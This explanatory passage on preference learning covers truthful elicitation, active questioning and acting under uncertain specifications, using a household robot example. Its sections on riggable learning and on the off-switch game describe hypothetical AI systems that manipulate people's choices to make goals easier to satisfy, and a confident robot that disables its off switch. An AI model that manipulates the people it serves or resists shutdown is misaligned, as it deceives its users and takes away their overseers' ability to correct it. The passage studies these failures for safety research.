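Another approach is to make people give up something they value when they lie. If the housemates show what they want by doing jobs themselves, someone who clears the desk only to mislead the robot loses time they would rather have spent on the shelf. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate how much this helps when three people vote on three options. When votes have no direct effect on the voter, a third of the possible preferences leave room for manipulation. When voters also receive the value of the option they vote for, the share falls to a ninth, and if that direct value is large enough, voting honestly is always best.

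The system can also create stakes with money. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, people report what each outcome would cost them, and the system chooses the outcome with the lowest total cost. Each person's payment is the cost the others would bear if that person took no part, minus the cost the others bear when that person takes part.

Suppose one of three housemates has to mend the shelf, and the effort would cost them £10, £15 and £20 respectively. The first gets the job and is paid £15, because the second would otherwise have done it at that cost. Claiming a cost of £14 wouldn't raise the first housemate's payment, and claiming £16 would lose them the job and their £5 profit. If the second claimed £9, they would get the job but be paid only £10, losing £5. Under a simpler rule that paid people whatever they claimed, the first housemate would do better by claiming £14.

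Few people can put a price on their effort, so Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate people's costs from comparisons. Each person answers K questions of the form "would you rather do this or that?", chosen to be as informative as possible. The system fits a cost function to each person's answers using the softmax rule, then computes the outcome and the payments from the estimates.

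Estimation errors make the guarantees approximate. With high probability, nobody can gain more than ε by answering falsely, and an honest person loses at most ε by taking part. If everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about ε per person. Since ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, halving it takes four times as many questions.

For repeated use, the system alternates between rounds of questions and increasingly long runs of ordinary allocations. It pays a fixed amount in the question rounds, so lying can't change what people receive in them. Over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average gain per round therefore tends to zero, though halving its upper bound takes eight times as many rounds.

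Landolt and colleagues tested the one-off version on simulated households that adjusted their heating to help an electricity grid. The true cost parameters ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. After 1,000 questions per household, a household that overstated its parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22 when the system paid people their estimated costs, but only 0.01 under VCG. Few real households would answer that many questions.

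The method also assumes that everyone's costs can be priced in money, depend linearly on known features and stay the same from round to round. Adding up prices gives more weight to people with money to spare. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues avoid payments partly because willingness to pay is a poor measure of what people want when their wealth differs. Somebody must also fund the payments. In the example, a job that costs £10 requires a payment of £15.

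The system must know each person's β too, since a wrong β would distort the estimated costs and therefore the payments.

### When the system changes what people choose

The system's actions can also distort the evidence. For example, a robot that hides the toolbox will get fewer requests to mend the shelf, even if the person still wants it mended. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, raised this problem for systems that act on what people want while still learning it. If such a system aims to score well on whatever specification it learns, it has a reason to steer the learning towards one that is easy to satisfy.

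*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, so a child who wants the highest score asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so took 1 point off the score under either career, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. The child learns nothing new by asking and only selects the answer that gives the higher score.

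In a grid version, both parents would say doctor, and the learner already had this information. It avoided asking them because, without an answer, it could count the banker's reward at half its value. It went directly to the money, and its expected score was 4.9. Under the correct specification it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

Rohin Shah's reply, in the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, is that a proper Bayesian can't do this. His argument rests on *conservation of expected evidence*, which says that a Bayesian's belief today equals the average of its possible beliefs tomorrow, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is:

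P(s) = the sum of P(observation) × P(s | observation) over all possible observations

In the running example, the system starts at 0.50 and expects to see a desk choice half the time. Its belief will then become 0.88 or 0.12, which averages 0.50, so the system can expect to become more certain but not to move its belief in a direction it chooses. Shah grants that a system would manipulate a fixed updating rule that ignores how the system's own actions affect the evidence.

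Armstrong answers that the assumptions linking behaviour to wants cause the problem. If a system assumes that people roughly know and pursue what they want, and can predict that someone given heroin will ask for more, then by its own assumptions giving that person heroin is an efficient way to satisfy them. Nothing in the system's model marks the request as a distortion, so the system isn't tricking itself.

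A small calculation shows when each of them is right. Suppose the robot asks which job to do, gives the two candidates equal prior probability, and sets β = 2. Doing the job that matters more is worth 1, and doing the other is worth 0. The person doesn't know that the robot's shelf repairs hold only 40% of the time. The robot can hide the toolbox before asking, in which case the person will think nobody can repair the shelf and will always ask for the desk.

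If the toolbox stays in view, the robot's belief in the requested job will be 0.88. It expects a value of 0.88 from clearing the desk after a desk request and 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.35 from mending the shelf after a shelf request, an average of 0.62. The value it expects from hiding the toolbox depends on how it interprets the request.

| How the robot interprets a desk request | Expected value, toolbox in view | Expected value, toolbox hidden | True average value of what it does |
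|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises the belief to 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Uninformative if the toolbox is hidden | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Shows what the person wants at that moment | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The robot in the first row has a fixed rule. It can push its belief from 0.50 to 0.88 by hiding the toolbox, so it violates conservation of expected evidence. Shah and Armstrong expect this robot to manipulate the person.

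Shah is right about the second row. This robot knows that the person will ask for the desk regardless of what they want, so hiding the toolbox would leave its belief at 0.50 and waste the question.

Armstrong is right about the third robot, whose candidates are "the desk always matters more" and "the shelf matters more while the toolbox is in view, and the desk matters more otherwise". Hiding the toolbox leaves its belief in each at 0.50, so it obeys conservation of expected evidence. But the robot still hides the toolbox, because clearing the desk is then right under both candidates.

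The third robot's assumption is unsafe partly because people often don't notice when a recorded choice isn't theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare pieces of text and secretly swapped some of their preferences. The participants didn't notice 91% of the swaps.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the system's actions can change the specification it expects to learn. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the specification depends only on facts outside the system's control. A process that isn't riggable can still be influenceable. In their chess example, a coin toss decides which side a program plays, and the program earns a point if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process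 isn't riggable. But the program reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Even an uninfluenceable learning process can reward manipulation if the specification is bad. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of the work, gives the example of a system that is certain from the start that it should make its teacher smile. Its actions can't change that specification, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

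Armstrong and colleagues propose learning from what people would have said if the system had followed a fixed default course of action. The robot would then try to satisfy the request the person would have made with the toolbox in plain view, so hiding the toolbox would only make that request harder to discover. In the grid, a learner built this way went straight to the correct career when it already knew what the mother would say. The method requires a sensible default and a reliable model of what people would have done under it. It also limits later correction, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs can be rigged.

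## Asking, acting and checking under an uncertain belief

A system with a belief of 0.88 in "desk matters more" could start on the desk, ask a question first, or propose a plan and wait for approval. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, how much trouble it is for the person to answer a question, and how far the belief can be trusted.

### Choosing the next question

One approach is to ask the question that should reduce uncertainty most. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. With two candidates, it is 1 when the odds are even and 0 when the system is certain:

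entropy = −[the sum of P(s) × log₂ P(s) over all candidates]

expected information gain = entropy now − [the sum of P(answer) × entropy after that answer, over all answers]

The other approach is to ask the question that should most improve the decision. Let V be the expected value of the best action under a given belief:

value of a question = [the sum of P(answer) × V after that answer, over all answers] − V now

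Suppose a robot has time for only one of two jobs. The job that matters more to the person is worth 1, and the other is worth 0.5. The robot can first ask which job the person would rather have done, and the person answers by the softmax rule with β = 4.

| Belief in "desk matters more" | Information gain (bits) | V now | Average V after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
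| 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

In the second row, the answer "desk" raises the belief to 0.98 and the answer "shelf" lowers it to 0.50. At 0.50 the two jobs are equally good, so the robot may as well clear the desk whichever answer the person gives.

However, a robot that looks only one question ahead can undervalue asking. Two "shelf" answers would lower its belief to 0.12 and change its choice, so asking two independent questions is worth 0.04, even though asking only the first is worth nothing.

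In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate these quantities. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, generates possible answers to each candidate question, and asks the most valuable question only if its value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. This method keeps asking for longer when the stakes are higher, unlike a rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence.

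With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01. The best of the alternatives, whose settings the researchers had tuned for that penalty, scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by never asking. The method asks only when it expects a net gain, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers.

### Questions aimed at what earlier teaching missed

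Information gain depends on the belief the system starts from. If demonstrations have made the system confident about something false, it will waste questions on other things. *Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, therefore edits the belief before choosing a question. The robot keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated well, discards what it learned about features they neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison has the highest expected information gain.

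In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the edited belief led to 13.0% higher reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions, with demonstrations that did not take into account either the distance to a person or whether the utensil pointed at them.

The robot can also explain to the person which neglected feature to attend to. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could find them. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations began to make learning worse after the first few questions, because answers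 about that feature alone can't show how to trade it off against the others.

### Guarantees for requested demonstrations

A system can request demonstrations instead of comparisons. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between requesting them to learn the reward and requesting them to find a policy with low regret. The two goals can call for different requests. Once it is clear that the desk matters more, learning how much more would improve the system's estimate of the reward without changing which job it does.

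The paper's method, PAC-EIG, aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The method requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether the current policy is right, nearly right or clearly wrong in each situation, relative to each alternative action.

The proof first shows that if no policy meets the goal yet, the current policy may be clearly wrong in some situation. Watching an expert in that situation yields at least a certain amount of information on average. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, repeated requests to watch the expert must eventually produce a policy that meets the goal.

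The resulting limit on the number of demonstrations is far too loose to use for planning. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In experiments on grids of that size with two starting squares, a version that gives more weight to squares the policy frequently visits met the goal within 50 single-step demonstrations. Methods aimed at learning the reward had higher regret. When the robot could start anywhere on a smaller grid, those methods worked about as well as methods aimed at reducing regret.

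An earlier method, which requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, failed completely on a grid with a "jail" square. No action matters in jail, so the expert acts at random there, and the method requested the same useless demonstration forever. Both of the paper's methods found the best policy within ten requests in all 16 trials.

The experts were programs with a known β. The guarantee also uses the system's own posterior, so a false assumption about the person can produce a policy that meets the goal according to that posterior but has high regret in practice.

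### Acting on several specifications at once

When each specification gives a numerical value, the system can choose the action with the highest expected value. Rules that are either satisfied or violated leave more room for choice. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, score a satisfied rule as 1 and a violated one as −1, and offer four criteria:

- *Most likely*: satisfy the most probable specification and ignore the rest.
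- *Maximum coverage*: maximise the sum of the scores, counting every specification equally.
- *Minimum regret*: maximise the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the specification's probability.
- *Chance constrained*: keep the most probable specifications until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, then weight those by probability.

To adapt one of their examples to the room, suppose the system assigns probability 0.05 to "clear the desk and leave the shelf alone", 0.15 to "file the papers and leave the shelf alone", and 0.80 to "mend the shelf". It can satisfy the first two together, but neither is compatible with the third.

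| Plan | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the desk and file the papers | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.80 = −0.60 |
| Mend the shelf | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | −0.05 − 0.15 + 0.80 = 0.60 |

Maximum coverage selects the desk work, and minimum regret selects the shelf. Shah and colleagues suggest maximum coverage when the specifications come from different experts, because it counts each expert's specification once. It makes little sense for specifications inferred from one person's behaviour, because a designer could change the plan just by splitting one candidate into two.

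They tested the other criteria on the dinner-table task, using a belief inferred from 30 demonstrations. The belief covered 25 specifications, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. The table gives the results of 20,000 simulated runs.

| Criterion | Specifications used | Runs that broke the required order |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 |
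| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 |

The most probable specification lacked one of the ordering rules, so a robot that followed it broke that rule about half the time. Using three specifications prevented nearly all the errors, even though the true one was not among them. The more cautious minimum-regret robot varied its behavior less, using 1,962 different orders, while the chance-constrained robots used more than 4,000.

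A system that shares control with a person can also adjust how much it helps. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, blend the person's movement with the robot's:

movement = (1 − γ) × person's input + γ × robot's input

Under assumptions about how the value of help varies, it can be proved that the amount of help, γ, should fall as the goal becomes less certain and rise as obstacles leave less room for error. However, a robot can help fully despite its uncertainty when every candidate goal calls for the same help. For example, a robot that doesn't know which job comes first can still sweep the floor if every job requires it.

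### Weighing a question against acting now

A person's answer may be useful for many later jobs, so its value depends on which jobs remain. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner for a robot with a known list of jobs. The robot can do each job itself, ask the person to do it, ask to be taught a skill, or ask how the person wants it done.

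Facility location is the problem of deciding which warehouses to open when each has an opening cost and a cost of serving each customer. In COIL the jobs are the customers. Teaching the robot a skill is like opening a warehouse that can serve many similar jobs, while asking the person to do a job serves only that one. Fast approximate methods exist for this problem, so the robot can plan again after every step. It asks about a preference when

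cost of asking + average cost of the best plan after the answer ≤ cost of the best plan now

In their simulations, asking about a preference carries a penalty of 20, and doing a job the wrong way carries a penalty of 100. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.88 to the more probable candidate, acting on it has an expected penalty of 12, so the robot should act without asking if there is only one job. If two jobs depend on the same preference, the expected penalty is 24 and the robot should ask, assuming that the answer removes the uncertainty.

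On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, COIL made an average of 1.5 preference requests, compared with 14 for a planner that asked whenever its confidence was low. COIL's average total cost was 870, against 1,075 for the other planner. Much of the saving came from not asking how the person wanted a job done when the person was going to do it. These averages cover only four runs, and the researchers chose the cost values. In a simple simulated grid where teaching had a low cost, COIL and the methods it was compared with all had the same total cost.

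### Acting with more goals than anyone could list

These calculations can't go through every candidate when there are more than 10^400 of them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies a problem of this size in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. The building area has 1,100 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types.

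The assistant's neural network uses what has happened so far to predict the type of block at each position, outputting 11,000 probabilities in total. It also predicts the person's next action. A search program uses both predictions to simulate the outcomes of different moves, and the network learns from the results. The assistant can therefore start with work that many plans share, such as digging the foundation, and leave the decorations until it has more evidence.

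Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 200 to 158. A standard reinforcement-learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together from the reward, built at most 7%. Most of its guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing.

Human players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed the other excess blocks. But it had learned from a collection of house designs, and a similar system for household chores would need a comparable collection of things people want.

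### When uncertainty gives a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's reward would let that person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose clearing the desk is worth 1 if the desk matters more and −1 if the shelf does, because the papers would end up in the way of the repair. Being switched off is worth 0. If the robot believes with probability p that the desk matters more, acting at once is worth 2p − 1. If the person makes the right decision with probability r, waiting for that decision is worth p + r − 1. For a robot that would otherwise act, the gain from waiting is therefore r − p.

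| Robot's belief that it should clear the desk | Gain from waiting, person always right | Gain from waiting, person right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the robot learns from the person's decision and loses nothing by waiting. If the person decides at random, waiting is never strictly better.

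When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the gain is

variance of the belief × how sharply approval rises with value − |average value| × chance that the person overrules the robot

As the belief narrows, the first term shrinks to zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

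Keeping the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the person did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence exactly. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many options.

The more serious objection is that a confident robot has no reason to wait, even if its belief is false. Suppose the shelf matters more, but the person hasn't noticed that it is broken and clears the desk five times. A robot that assumes they knew about both jobs will assign a probability of 0.99995 to "desk matters more". By its own calculation, it should disable its off switch unless the person errs less than once in 22,000 decisions. If the person now notices the shelf and reaches for the switch, the robot will treat that as a mistake.

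Carey (2017) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, with examples in which errors in the programmed reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module rather than that of an entire prior. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game system does respect shutdown, including that the person never requests it unnecessarily and that the system knows everything the person has observed. The second condition fails when someone switches a robot off because of a phone call the robot didn't hear.

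Unconditional obedience has a drawback too, since people sometimes give orders that don't serve them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model includes unnecessary features still does better for its owner than one that follows every order. This is a reason for a robot to use judgment about ordinary requests, where mistakes do little harm, but a poor reason to let it judge whether to stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. A system built that way would have just as much reason to stop after becoming confident about the desk.

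### Checking the system before relying on it

A designer can't observe the true specification, so no single test can confirm an inferred one. Four checks detect different failures, and each misses some.

The first check is to predict choices that were not used in the inference. Dong and colleagues' version of the flight task shows the system five rounds of choices and tests it on a sixth. This reveals a belief that is confident but fits badly. For the indifferent person who picked the desk 14 times in 25, the system became nearly certain of one candidate and would predict the desk 88% of the time. It would do worse than a coin toss on new choices. The check can't distinguish between specifications that predict the same choices. Behaviour alone is also not enough to separate what people want from the errors they make.

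The next test is calibration, which groups predictions by their stated probability and counts how often they come true. If the system gives 100 desk choices a probability of 0.88 each, about 88 should happen. A count of 70 would suggest that β is too high or that the options are wrong. Dong and colleagues found that their language models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases. They scored only the top answer, while the value of a question depends on the probabilities of all the candidates. Calibration also can't reveal that a system has learned nothing about when preferences change. If someone picks the desk on 60% of days, always predicting 60% is perfectly calibrated, even if the choice depends entirely on whether guests are coming.

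The next step is to repeat the test with the options at different levels of difficulty. A system that has confused how easy an option is with how much the person values it may predict well as long as the shelf is hard to mend. In the earlier example, the explanations in which the shelf's value was 0.5 and 1.5 led to the same prediction until a neighbour made the shelf easier to mend. This check misses errors that stay the same as difficulty changes. If the person always overlooks the shelf, making it easier to mend won't change their choices, and the system may infer that they don't care about it.

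Finally, an evaluation should measure regret as well as prediction. In the same example, suppose the shelf is really worth 1.5 and the desk 1. A robot that believes the other explanation predicts the person's current choices perfectly, but it clears the desk when it could have mended the shelf, so its regret is 0.5. *AssistanceZero* also found a gap between prediction and performance. The model that best predicted human players was trained only to imitate them, and it finished 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real players. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted slightly less well but built at nearly the human pace, and models of that kind produced the best assistants.

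Measuring regret requires a benchmark for what the person wants. A simulated person provides an exact benchmark, but a designer who wrongly assumes that people notice every option will probably build simulated people who notice every option. With real people, the designer can have the robot do each job on different days and ask which result they preferred, or measure how much work the robot saved them. Low regret on those days doesn't prove that the specification is right, because a wrong specification may recommend the same actions as the right one until circumstances change.
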